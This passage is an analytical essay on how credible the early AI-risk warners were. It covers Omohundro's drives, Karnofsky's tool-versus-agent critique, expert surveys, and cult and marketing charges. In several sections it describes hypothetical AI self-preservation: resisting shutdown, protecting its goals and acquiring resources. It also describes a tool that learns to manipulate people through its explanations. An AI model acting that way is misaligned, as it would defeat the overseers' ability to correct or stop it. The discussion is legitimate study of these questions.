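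The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, gave the fullest early defence of claim 4, that capable systems would tend to seek power and self-preservation. The transcript of his ten-minute conference talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains the reasoning with a chess-playing robot:

1. A better algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a reason to improve its own software.
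2. Inconsistent preferences waste resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles. A system that removes such flaws from itself ends up behaving as if it were maximising a single score, which economists call a utility function.
3. If its goal changed, the robot would stop winning games, so it has a reason to protect its utility function.
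4. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so it has a reason to resist.
5. More energy, matter and computing power would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now.

The argument works well for systems that act in the world to achieve a goal, which are the only systems Omohundro called intelligent. But Step 2 doesn't rule out a perfectly consistent system whose utility function gives the highest score to obeying a request to shut down. Whether the robot resists therefore depends on whether its makers gave it a goal, and on what that goal is. Omohundro described the drives as tendencies that exist unless someone explicitly counteracts them. He argued that a clever system would get round crude barriers, such as a block on editing its own code, but he did not show that every safeguard would fail.

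Yudkowsky (2008) concentrated on claim 5, that intended goals are hard to instil, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press book that Bostrom co-edited. He opened by saying that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. One of his examples was a story, which he did not vouch for, about an army that trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. The network did well on the army's photographs but failed in use, because the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and it had learned to recognise the weather. The story shows how a program can satisfy its trainers without learning what they had in mind, but not that such an error would survive in a system competent enough to be dangerous, which people would presumably have tested far more.

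In *The Singularity* (2010), the fourth author, the philosopher of mind David Chalmers, broke the argument for an intelligence explosion into premises that a critic could attack one by one. By "AI" he meant a system at least as intelligent as an average person, by "AI+" one more intelligent than any person, and by "AI++" one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, "absent defeaters" such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

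Chalmers supported the first premise by arguing that if the brain is a machine and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, they will be able to build something that behaves as intelligently as a person. The doubtful premise is the third, which relies on Good's reasoning that a better designer can design a still better designer. Each improvement might be harder to make than the last. For example, if the first generation gained 10% in intelligence and every later gain were half the size of the one before, the total gain would never exceed about 21%. Chalmers also had to assume that intelligence can be measured and compared across systems.

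A hostile account of his earlier talk, on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009), complained that he had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++ and that few listeners seemed impressed. He defined all three in the published paper. He also distinguished his view from the bolder forecasts of the time, saying he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat more than one half.

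These four judgments were not fully independent. Bostrom cited Yudkowsky, and Omohundro credited Carl Shulman, who worked with Yudkowsky's institute, with additions to his paper. Chalmers had known the basic idea since his student days, but an invitation to speak at the institute's conference, the 2009 Singularity Summit, prompted him to write about it. By Goldman's reasoning, their agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that each could have caught the others' mistakes. Chalmers plausibly could have caught mistakes, at least in the logic of the intelligence explosion. None of the four had tested the danger by experiment, because no one had a system capable enough.

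### What looked like crankery, and what did not

Three of the four authors had doctorates. The observer would have had the most doubts about Yudkowsky, who had no degree and published most of his early work through his own institute and mailing lists. Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) collects several startling examples of this work, and the documents it quotes were public in the 2000s.

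| Date | What Yudkowsky or the institute said | When an observer could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Transformative nanotechnology would probably arrive "no later than 2010", with extinction the likely result unless superintelligence came first | End of 2010 |
| 2001 | The institute's AI would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010" | Likeliest dates gone by the end of 2010, full range by 2020 |
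| 2001 | Flare, a new programming language, would solve problems that no other language realistically could | Within a few years, from whether anyone used it |
| 2005 | A very small team of brilliant programmers might build the decisive AI, using an unpublished theory | No date given |

Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and expects a full survey of Yudkowsky's predictions to look better. Yudkowsky was also about 20 when he made the nanotechnology forecast. Even so, the plan to build a world-changing machine with a handful of people, a private theory and a home-made programming language would have reminded many readers of inventors with perpetual motion machines. An observer in 2005 could call these forecasts overconfident, but nobody could say until the end of 2010 that the nanotechnology forecast had failed and that the most likely dates for the AI had passed.

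Yudkowsky publicly dropped several of his old claims, which a typical crank would not do. Chalmers noted that Yudkowsky's 1996 essay predicting a singularity by 2021 was by then labeled "obsolete". When Yudkowsky announced a draft of his chapter on AI risk, he asked readers to link to it instead of *Creating Friendly AI*, a long document he had written a few years earlier. According to Garfinkel, he eventually disowned everything he had written before 2003. But Garfinkel adds that Yudkowsky's published regrets were mostly about having underrated the danger of AI, and that he had less to say about having been too sure of his dates and designs. If he revised his conclusions without becoming less confident, he passed only part of the test.

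The group also argued with its critics in public. Yudkowsky debated Hanson at length in 2008. In 2012 the *LessWrong* post *against "AI risk"* argued that the forum's focus on one scenario sometimes made it look like a doomsday cult. Shulman answered that he had looked into nuclear winter, engineered diseases, asteroids and several other dangers, and thought none of them was both as large and as neglected as AI. His comparison is open to doubt, but he had made it before replying and gave his reasons for each danger.

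Some academics also took the subject seriously. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered a symposium of 26 contributions on his paper, although some developed their own ideas and barely discussed his. The leading AI textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig, gave the topic about three and a half pages. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange that quotes Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, telling AI developers that they "really should listen" to Yudkowsky even if it was annoying to admit he was right. Praise from one person in that position is weak evidence about the field as a whole, but cranks seldom receive it.

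### What the experts said

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, came closest to providing an official view. Its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Sebastian Thrun. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009.

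Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The group working on long-term concerns suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and turning attention to shorter-term problems. For an outsider deferring to experts, this counted seriously against claim 3 (a sudden leap by a single project) and claim 6 (catastrophe is the likely default). The panelists were eminent, had spent time on the subject, and had looked at earlier writing about an intelligence explosion.

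But Horvitz and Selman gave almost no reasons. They mentioned a rationale for scientists' comfort but didn't set it out, beyond saying that progress in AI had been steady and, to many in the field, disappointingly slow. They also said that popular novels and films had fuelled the fear of losing control. They did not mention Omohundro's argument, published the year before, or Yudkowsky's chapter, so a reader could not tell whether the panel had rejected the case for claims 4 and 5 or never considered it. About five years later, in slides titled *Intelligence Explosion: Science or Fiction?*, Selman recalled that the warnings "came from outside AI" and had seemed too alarmist. That suggests the panel relied partly on a dissent heuristic of its own.

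The panel's members also had a stake in the answer, because fear of runaway machines could hurt their field's reputation and funding. This doesn't make them wrong, any more than the institute's need for donations made Yudkowsky wrong.

People who cite the skeptical experts often leave out what they recommended. The experts thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex computer systems would be valuable, to limit unexpected outcomes. Some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely one was. The experts also worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to build malware that learned about its victims, and they recommended starting on defences before anyone had seen such an attack.

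Surveys from these years gave a different impression. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011, and the median answer among 35 respondents was a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050. In 2012 and 2013 Vincent Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, including people at specialist conferences and highly cited AI researchers, and 170 of the 549 people replied. Their median answers were a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. On average they gave about a 31% chance that the long-run result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

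People who attend a conference on superhuman AI are more likely than others to expect it, and people who bother to answer a survey about it may be too. Bostrom helped to run both polls and was a warner himself. Muehlhauser and Salamon would have gained from treating such polls as authoritative, but they wrote in their 2011 draft that asking experts had not proved useful for long-range forecasting. They concluded that any analysis had to allow for a wide range of dates. That conclusion was sensible, and it counts against anyone who was sure whether or not AI was near.

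### Karnofsky's critique and the institute's replies

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky published the sort of examination of the Singularity Institute that its supporters often said it lacked. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. He had no credentials in AI, but he had read most of what the institute had published and talked at length with its supporters. He recommended that donors not fund the institute, and he posted his conclusions on *LessWrong*, where the people best able to rebut them would see them.

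His first objection was that even a "Friendly" AI built as the institute proposed would be extraordinarily dangerous. He asked readers to imagine that its designers had a formal argument for its safety, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone then switched it on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers prove a scheme secure and later find that the proof was wrong or that they had defined "secure" badly.

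Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, agreed that building a Friendly AI was very hard and added further ways it could go wrong. But he thought not trying would be worse, because somebody would then build an unfriendly one. On claim 5, the institute and its most careful critic therefore drew different conclusions from a difficulty they both accepted.

Karnofsky's second objection was that the institute had ignored the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out which route is best and displays it, and the user decides whether to drive there. Karnofsky described the two designs like this:

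- a tool calculates which action would do best on some measure, given the data it has, and then explains the result to a person;
- an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action.

He thought that nearly all software can run as a tool, and that a very powerful tool would have no motive to deceive anyone. People could use it to test ideas about safety before building any agent. He pointed out that Omohundro had simply defined AI as something with goals, and that he had found practically nothing public from the institute explaining why advanced AI would have to be an agent.

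In a long reply, Yudkowsky's best argument was that for hard problems, most of the danger is hidden in the step "explain the result to a person". A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions. A future system might propose a DNA sequence that supposedly cures cancer, and the user would have to trust it because no human could check the prediction. If the designers tried to fix this by rewarding the program for explanations that people find satisfying, they would be training it to influence people. Yudkowsky also denied that software naturally waits for permission, noting that cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without asking. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams built only tools, the seventh might build an agent because agents are more useful.

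A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* described this happening on a small scale. He would write a program that answered a question and, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible. Despite long experience, he still got surprises.

These replies show that a tool could be dangerous and might not stay a tool, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent or that testing on tools would teach people little. Yudkowsky also argued that the institute could hardly be negligent for not having discussed tool AI, since many well-known thinkers, from Good to Minsky, had not treated it as the obvious answer either. That is a fair reply to the charge of negligence, but it doesn't answer Karnofsky's main complaint, that the argument for claim 4 had been in print for four years with its most important assumption undefended.

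The third objection was that the institute's scenario needed many specific things to happen together. Progress so far had come from specialised programs that got better in one area after another. Before general AI arrived, such programs might change the world so much that any theory of Friendliness written in 2012 would be useless. Karnofsky compared some of the work to designing Facebook before anyone used the Internet. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

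Muehlhauser answered that the case needed much less than a sudden leap. It needed only that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they won't necessarily do what people want, that research can improve the odds, and that this research should start early because it may take a long time. This argument is stronger because it assumes less, but it also changed the emphasis. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's 2010 summary, described the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion, and Muehlhauser admitted that Yudkowsky had spent a lot of time arguing for a rapid one. An observer could fairly have given the new argument credit and still asked why the old one had been so prominent.

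Karnofsky was harsher about the organisation. He thought its members believed, without good evidence, that they were more rational than other people, and so blamed critics' reasoning when they should have re-examined their own. He also objected that they had few impressive endorsements, had set themselves few tests they could fail, and spent much of their time on things other than AI. In an interview Karnofsky (2011) recorded the year before, for example, they had described a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition. In 2009 the institute lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget of $541,080.

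Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that the complaints about the institute's past competence were largely right. He said that two former employees had taken the money, that courts had ordered them to repay it, and that at least three staff members now checked the accounts. He thought he and his colleagues had often overestimated their own rationality. When he took over and phoned the institute's advisers, most told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky conceded in the same discussion that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it.

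Cranks rarely respond to a hostile review by publicly agreeing with half of it, so the exchange is probably the best evidence from the whole period that the early warners weren't cranks. But it is evidence of their honesty, and much weaker evidence about whether their forecasts were right.

### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' rule, in the odds form given earlier, shows roughly how much all this might have counted as evidence. The numbers below are invented. The claim is the broad one that advanced AI would pose a serious danger of catastrophe unless people took special precautions. The observer starts with either a 5% or a 0.5% chance that a claim of this kind is true.

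Together, the crank markers get a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The public reversals and open debate get a ratio of 2, and the interest of serious academics gets a ratio of 3. The product of these ratios is 2, so the odds double.

| Starting probability | After the crank markers (× 1/3) | After reversals and open debate (× 2) | After academic interest (× 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (odds 1 to 19) | 1.7% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
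| 0.5% (odds 1 to 199) | 0.17% | 0.33% | 1.0% |

The base rate again matters most: the two observers agree about every sign and still end up almost a factor of ten apart.

The ratio of 3 for academic interest is probably too high. If Chalmers and others became interested mainly because the institute was good at arguing in public and organising conferences, their interest partly repeats the evidence in the previous column. In the extreme case the ratio falls to 1, and an observer who started at 5% ends at 3.4%. The calculation also omits the AAAI panel's skepticism. With academic interest kept at 3, a ratio of 1/2 for the panel would cancel the doubling and return both observers to where they started.

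So the indirect signs did not come close to showing that the warners were right. But they did not justify dismissing the warners either, because a chance of a few per cent, or even 1%, of a worldwide catastrophe is high by the standards people apply to bridges or aircraft.

### Believing a warning and paying for research

Karnofsky had separated these two decisions in 2010. On the blog of GiveWell (2010) he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and that it was "a shame that many laugh off such discussion". In the same post he said the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. He could consistently believe both, because whether to fund research depends on more than whether the danger is real. In simple form, a research programme is worth its cost if:

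probability of the catastrophe × share of that risk the research removes × size of the loss > cost

A simple estimate treats the lower result from the table, 1%, as the probability of the catastrophe itself. It assumes that a year of research costs $541,080, the institute's budget for 2009, and removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. With 7 billion people alive in 2012, the research would save an expected 0.01 × 0.0001 × 7 billion, or 7,000 lives, at about $77 each. Hardly any charity could match that, even before counting future generations.

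A reader should be suspicious of this, because the figure of one ten-thousandth had no basis. If the research removes one billionth of the risk, the same calculation gives 0.07 of a life, at a cost of about $7.7 million per life saved. An observer in 2012 could not have known which figure was closer. The share might even have been negative. Karnofsky thought that if the institute's work affected the risk at all, it would increase it, by encouraging people to build agents. In that case, the more lives are at stake, the more harm the research would be expected to do, and the calculation counts 7 billion.

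Philosophers know the general problem as Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment that Yudkowsky published in 2007. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people by magic if he doesn't get it. However small the chance that he is telling the truth, he can always name a number large enough to make paying seem worthwhile. Karnofsky accused some of the institute's supporters of arguing this way when they said that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. He also noted that Yudkowsky and other leading figures rejected that argument and thought the probability of a large effect was not tiny.

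That defence is reasonable for the danger itself. A figure between 1% and 10% is far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging, and people could argue about it using evidence that might have supported either side. But people could still be misled by an invented tiny number for the share of the risk that the research would remove, so a donor in 2012 had reason to ask how anyone would know that the research was working.

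The AAAI panel's proposals did better by this standard than the institute's plans. Methods for verifying what complex software will do are useful to hospitals and airlines even if AI never threatens anyone, and engineers can tell whether the methods work. Research into whether an intelligence explosion was likely would have cost little, and its results could have justified spending less as well as more. The case for these proposals doesn't depend on multiplying a guess by the world's population.

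Karnofsky considered reducing the risk of extinction a promising cause and suggested that donors set money aside for it until better organisations appeared. Muehlhauser answered that reforming his institute would be easier than starting a new one, partly because it had already gathered donors and people willing to work on an unpopular subject. He accepted that if someone founded a more effective and equally flexible group, his institute should probably close and direct its supporters to the new one.

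### The seven claims as they stood in 2012

Claim 1, that human-level AI is feasible and would be momentous, deserved some belief as well as attention. Chalmers's argument from the brain was good, few of his opponents denied that the brain is some sort of physical system, and the AAAI panel was skeptical of an intelligence explosion and loss of control rather than of this claim. An observer had no basis for confidence either way about claim 2, that human-level AI could come within decades. Yudkowsky's predicted dates had already proved wrong, and the surveys covered small, self-selected groups.

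The evidence for claim 5, that intended goals are hard to instil, was better than its reputation, since even Karnofsky accepted the difficulty while rejecting most of the conclusions the institute drew from it. He thought patient testing on tools might get round the problem, so its difficulty depended on whether people would have time to test. Claim 4, on power-seeking, was a sound argument about agents with fixed and far-reaching goals, but nobody had shown that AI would take that form. Both claims deserved study by people who knew how to build AI systems, and very few such people were studying them.

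Claim 3, the sudden leap by one project, deserved investigation because such a leap would leave no time to correct mistakes. The published support for it was mostly analogies and Good's reasoning about designers. Claim 6, that catastrophe is the likely default, depended on claims 4 and 5 both being true, and usually on claim 3 as well. Garfinkel reports that Yudkowsky later recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% in those years, much higher than the arguments then in print could support.

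Claim 7, that the proposed remedies would help, was the weakest. Bostrom ended his 2003 paper by recommending that people build superintelligence with great care but "as soon as possible", partly so that it could protect them from nanotechnology. The institute had planned to build it with a few gifted programmers. A donor in those years who was convinced of the danger and trusted the people who had pointed it out would have been paying to speed up the development of superintelligence.

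## Weighing the charge that AI risk is crankery or a cult

After Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2014, many people rejected the case for AI risk for reasons that had little to do with his arguments. They thought the worry was premature, a religion in disguise, the product of a disreputable ideology, or a cover for somebody's interests. Someone who accepts any of these objections can still ask how much less likely it makes the claims about AI.

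Some critics simply laughed. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview on Scientific American's former blog network, the writer gives two examples of smart people with preposterous beliefs: Yudkowsky, and a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. People laugh at strange ideas whether or not they are true, so laughter is almost no evidence either way. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) gives the example of two clowns, one who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Both are equally easy to mock, but pointing out a contradiction works only against the one who is wrong.

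### What a belief's origin can show

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by how people came to believe it. Someone who forecasts rain by tossing a coin may still be right. An essay on the Social Science Research Council's website comes close to this fallacy. Its author finds that predictions of AI doom resemble older prophecies of the apocalypse, and infers that they matter less for policy. Even if the resemblance were exact, a misaligned system could still do what the warners fear.

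How someone came to a belief matters more when a listener is relying on their word. A person who predicts rain by tossing a coin may be right, but nobody should take an umbrella because of the prediction. A debunking explanation is an account of why people hold a belief that would work equally well if the belief were false. Bayes' rule shows how much such an account can weaken the case for that belief.

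Suppose an expert would endorse a warning 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. Now suppose half of these experts want a cause so badly that they would endorse the warning either way. The chance of an endorsement is then 90% if the warning is true and 60% if it is false, so the ratio drops to 1.5. If all of them wanted a cause that badly, the ratio would be 1, but it would never go below 1. Showing that experts wanted a cause can therefore remove the support their testimony gave a warning, but it isn't evidence that the warning is false.

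### Too early to worry

The best-known complaint that worry about AI came too soon is Andrew Ng's comparison of it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that translation programs had been given nearly all the text that exists in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people did. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said that AI that turned evil might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work productively on something so distant.

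Ng's argument is about timing, and he didn't use it to call anyone a crank. A year later, according to Fortune (2016), he said he had no objection to committees on the subject but did not want to be on one.

MIRI answers such complaints by arguing that people lose little by starting early if the problem is easy, and lose a great deal by starting late if it is hard. That argument leaves out the possibility that early work is useless, which worried Karnofsky in 2012. But Ng's claim that nobody could do productive work looked doubtful soon after he made it, because in 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out problems that researchers could study on existing systems. Ng also described the danger as machines becoming sentient or evil, but the early arguments required neither, and Omohundro's example was a chess robot with no feelings or malice.

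In 2015 Ng's opinion counted against claim 2, that human-level AI could come within decades, because he was an expert talking about his own field. It had little bearing on claims 4 and 5, about power-seeking and about instilling goals. It is now much weaker evidence against claim 2, because AI systems translate well and have advanced much faster than a timescale of centuries would suggest.

### A religion for programmers

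The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made the religion charge most fully in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he gave in Zagreb and posted on his site, Idle Words. He asked his audience to imagine strangers in robes and beads arriving at the door with an irrefutable case that a UFO will land in two years. Someone taking the inside view would weigh their arguments, while someone taking the outside view would notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they are a cult.

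Cegłowski thought AI risk looked bad from the outside because its believers expect an all-knowing, all-powerful being that will be either benevolent or a devil, say people must act now, and need money. He counted four ways in which superintelligence offers them immortality, one of which relies on whoever runs our simulated universe having kept backups. People still make the charge, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* summarised his talk approvingly in June 2026.

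Much of this likeness would exist even if the warners were right. Anyone who correctly foresaw a worldwide catastrophe would think the stakes enormous, feel that time was short and ask for money. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), nearly every Western thinker suddenly worried after the First World War that war with ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. This apocalyptic fear was a response to machine guns and industrial supply lines. A far deadlier war did follow, though civilisation survived it. MIRI gives the example of the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. If he had predicted that he would save a billion lives, anyone taking the outside view would have counted his grandiosity against him.

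The promise of immortality is a better sign of error, since people may believe in it because they want to live for ever. That motive fits the optimists better than Yudkowsky, who now expects everyone to die. Critics explain his views psychologically too. In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Watkins (2025) traces them to an obsession with death and fear of a "techno-deity".

In his 2025 review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander offered psychological explanations for both belief and disbelief in AI risk. He suggested that people reject the warning because it would change everything if it were true, which would be inconvenient. Then he imagined a skeptic saying of him that every twenty-something needs a crusade and that AI happened to be his. Such explanations are easy to produce for either side, so none of them should change an estimate of the risk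 much.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, applied the word "cult" to optimists as well. The Decoder's *AI doomsayers are creating a cult of despair, two leading researchers warn* reports that he had heard from people who had stopped saving for retirement because they expected AI to kill them, and from others who had stopped because they expected it to bring abundance. Some members of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt AI development, described months of grief and trouble sleeping. These are real harms, but a true warning could cause them too. Yann LeCun, who spoke of "apocalyptic cults" in the same exchange, accepted that nobody should dismiss a risk merely because it frightens people.

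Chollet also made a separate, technical case against an intelligence explosion, and readers can judge it and MIRI's reply without deciding whether anyone belongs to a cult. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) responds to his case passage by passage. For example, Chollet complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower that lets its holders reshape their environment, and MIRI replied that humans look like that to a chimpanzee.

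In the strongest part of his talk, Cegłowski describes learning that he was very easy to persuade. He used to drive home at night listening to conspiracy theorists on the radio, and would arrive convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. If 90% of true arguments and 80% of false ones would convince a listener, then his being convinced is only weak evidence that an argument is true, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. MIRI replied that once people have heard good arguments, they needn't put much weight on whether the speaker looked like a crank. That holds for people who can tell good arguments from bad ones, but Goldman's novice often can't, and so has reason to consider the speaker as well.

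Cegłowski's opening example helps his case less. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether it might set the atmosphere on fire. He calls this a legitimate concern and says they could settle it by analysis because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. But he thinks people understand minds about as well as seventeenth-century alchemists understood matter. If so, nobody can prove that advanced AI is dangerous or do the calculation that would show it is safe.

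Sigal Samuel's 2025 essay for Vox, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, is milder than its title. Samuel found it hard to hold the case for doom and the case for AI as "normal technology" in mind together, just as it is hard to see both the rabbit and the duck in the well-known drawing. She took this as a sign that each side has a worldview, in which assumptions, evidence and values fit together so closely that a faulty part is hard to spot. If she is right, coherence is weak evidence for either the doomers' story or the skeptics'.

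### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2024 the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published a paper about a group of ideas they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism is a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, and longtermists think effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

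*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's case. They trace transhumanism back to twentieth-century eugenicists, show that the same people turn up in several of the movements, and quote discriminatory statements by some leading figures. They conclude that eugenic ideals lie behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can perform almost any task. They also conclude that talk of existential risk helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm they already do.

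The anonymous-looking objection in *Against TESCREALISM* is that a critic can always invent a set that puts a target in bad company.

The warning is fair, but this set is not arbitrary. Bostrom became a transhumanist two decades before *Superintelligence*, according to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, and he, Yudkowsky and Hanson had all posted to the extropians' mailing list.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share premises they rarely state, but denies that they share one ideology. Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the TESCREAL bundle. Both men think that human minds are not special and that AI is one of the most important technologies. Yet Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research, and Andreessen thinks that people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. If the same intellectual background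 leads to opposite views of the danger, it is almost no evidence of which view is right. But it does weaken their agreement as evidence for claim 1, that human-level AI is feasible and would be momentous, because they may have taken that claim from the same source.

Brennan thinks the disagreement is really about facts, because anyone who believed that AI might cause extinction within 30 years would worry about it, whatever their philosophy. Citing Gebru and Torres to show that the danger is imaginary misreads them. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that nobody can properly test an AGI for safety, because it has no defined use to test it against. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research.

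Critics who concentrate on pedigree can also miss the argument. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, discusses AI speculation alongside science fiction, religiosity and charlatanism, and objects that software with a fixed goal would not have domination as its ultimate purpose. Omohundro had made a different claim, that such a system would seek power as a means to its goal.

The ideology is easier to see in the remedies. Yudkowsky told Samuel that superintelligence is the only thing humanity can bet on to eventually colonise the galaxies, so he wants people to build it one day. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky and Soares weakly suggest using a halt of several decades to enhance human intelligence. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* accuses the pair of keeping this worldview out of their book. Readers who don't share that worldview have reason to look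 harder at claim 7, that the proposed remedies would help, but not to conclude that a misaligned system would be safe.

### Marketing and other motives

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published by Andreessen Horowitz in June 2023, Andreessen divided the people calling for AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who stand to profit from the rules. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his view that the Baptists are naive and that the Bootleggers often get the protection from competitors they want.

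Other critics suspect that the warnings are a sales technique. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* says "The paranoia is the marketing" and quotes the journalist Brian Merchant's argument that a company selling fearsome power needn't worry about scaring off customers. Ng instead told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem of lost jobs.

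These suspicions give an onlooker good reason to discount what the head of an AI company says about the danger of its products, since he might say it even if it were false. They apply much less to a professor with no product, or to MIRI, which wants a ban on the whole industry's research. The companies also took the idea that AI is dangerous from people who had been worrying about it for years. The same test applies to optimists. Disconnect pointed out that optimism about AI raises the value of the companies Andreessen's firm invests in.

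The cult charge and the marketing charge can't both be fully true of the same person, because a cult member believes the message, while a marketer only needs customers to believe it. Truthdig reports that MIRI does not match its employees' retirement contributions, which would be odd if the people there privately expected to grow old.

### Certainty

A few observable traits of the warners' community deserve some weight because they are more common in groups that have gone wrong. One is the extreme certainty of some warners, though others are far less sure. When Yudkowsky first met the reporter who wrote The New York Times' 2025 article *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down*, he put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%. Soares objected to Samuel's use of the word "risk", arguing that people don't talk about "gravity risk" in a car heading for a cliff.

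| Warner | Stated chance | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 99.5% | Death from AI |
| Soares | Above 95% | Superintelligence killing everyone |
| Most people in AI safety, in Alexander's description | 5%, 15% or 30% | AI turning against humanity catastrophically |
| Alexander | Under 25% | Doom |
| Carlsmith, in 2022 | Above 10% | Catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 |

Part of the gap is a matter of definition, since Soares is talking about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, while Carlsmith's figure includes the chance that nobody does. But most of it is real disagreement. A probability of 99.5% means odds of 199 to 1, which are about 1,100 times higher than the odds implied by 15%. The two camps have read much the same arguments, so Yudkowsky is unlikely to have evidence that strong that the others have never seen, and at least one camp is badly misjudging the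 evidence it has.

Yudkowsky had also been very sure of his early dates, which were wrong, so an onlooker can reasonably give his word little weight on claim 6, that catastrophe is the likely default. Doubting him doesn't weaken the case of someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The range of estimates also counts against the cult charge, because cults don't usually let members differ this much about the central doctrine.

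### A leader and a closed circle

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has a central figure, Yudkowsky, but no standard argument for critics to answer. Yudkowsky's influence on who joined is hard to dispute. Alexander says he still meets bright students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who admit in private that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction brought them into the field. By Goldman's reasoning, agreement among a hundred researchers recruited this way is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred who came to the subject separately.

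Although these people joined because of him, they don't generally defer to him. Most reject his probability estimate and his proposed ban, and some went to work at the laboratories he wants to stop. Alexander's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is also more critical than a guru's followers would usually write. He praises the book and recommends it to ordinary readers, but attacks its central scenario, in which a company tries a new technique that suddenly makes its AI far more capable. Alexander thinks the authors invented the technique to get the abrupt leap they expect. He says he has argued with them about such leaps and still doesn't understand why they believe in them.

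The evidence on insularity is mixed. Book and Sword's *The Social and Intellectual Context of AI Doomerism* argues that outsiders who consider these ideas one at a time will miss how closely the people behind them are connected. Aaronson's *Book Review* of the journalist Tom Chivers's book about the rationalists, however, says that rationalists "positively relish" challenges that would be fatal to their worldview if they held up. Aaronson is a friend of the community, so he is partly vouching for friends. *LessWrong* also hosts hostile material, such as Landau Taylor's *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*. Commenters there called the essay very poor and criticized its forecasts. They had at least read it, but a group can enjoy arguing with critics without ever changing its mind.

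### Arguments that nothing could count against

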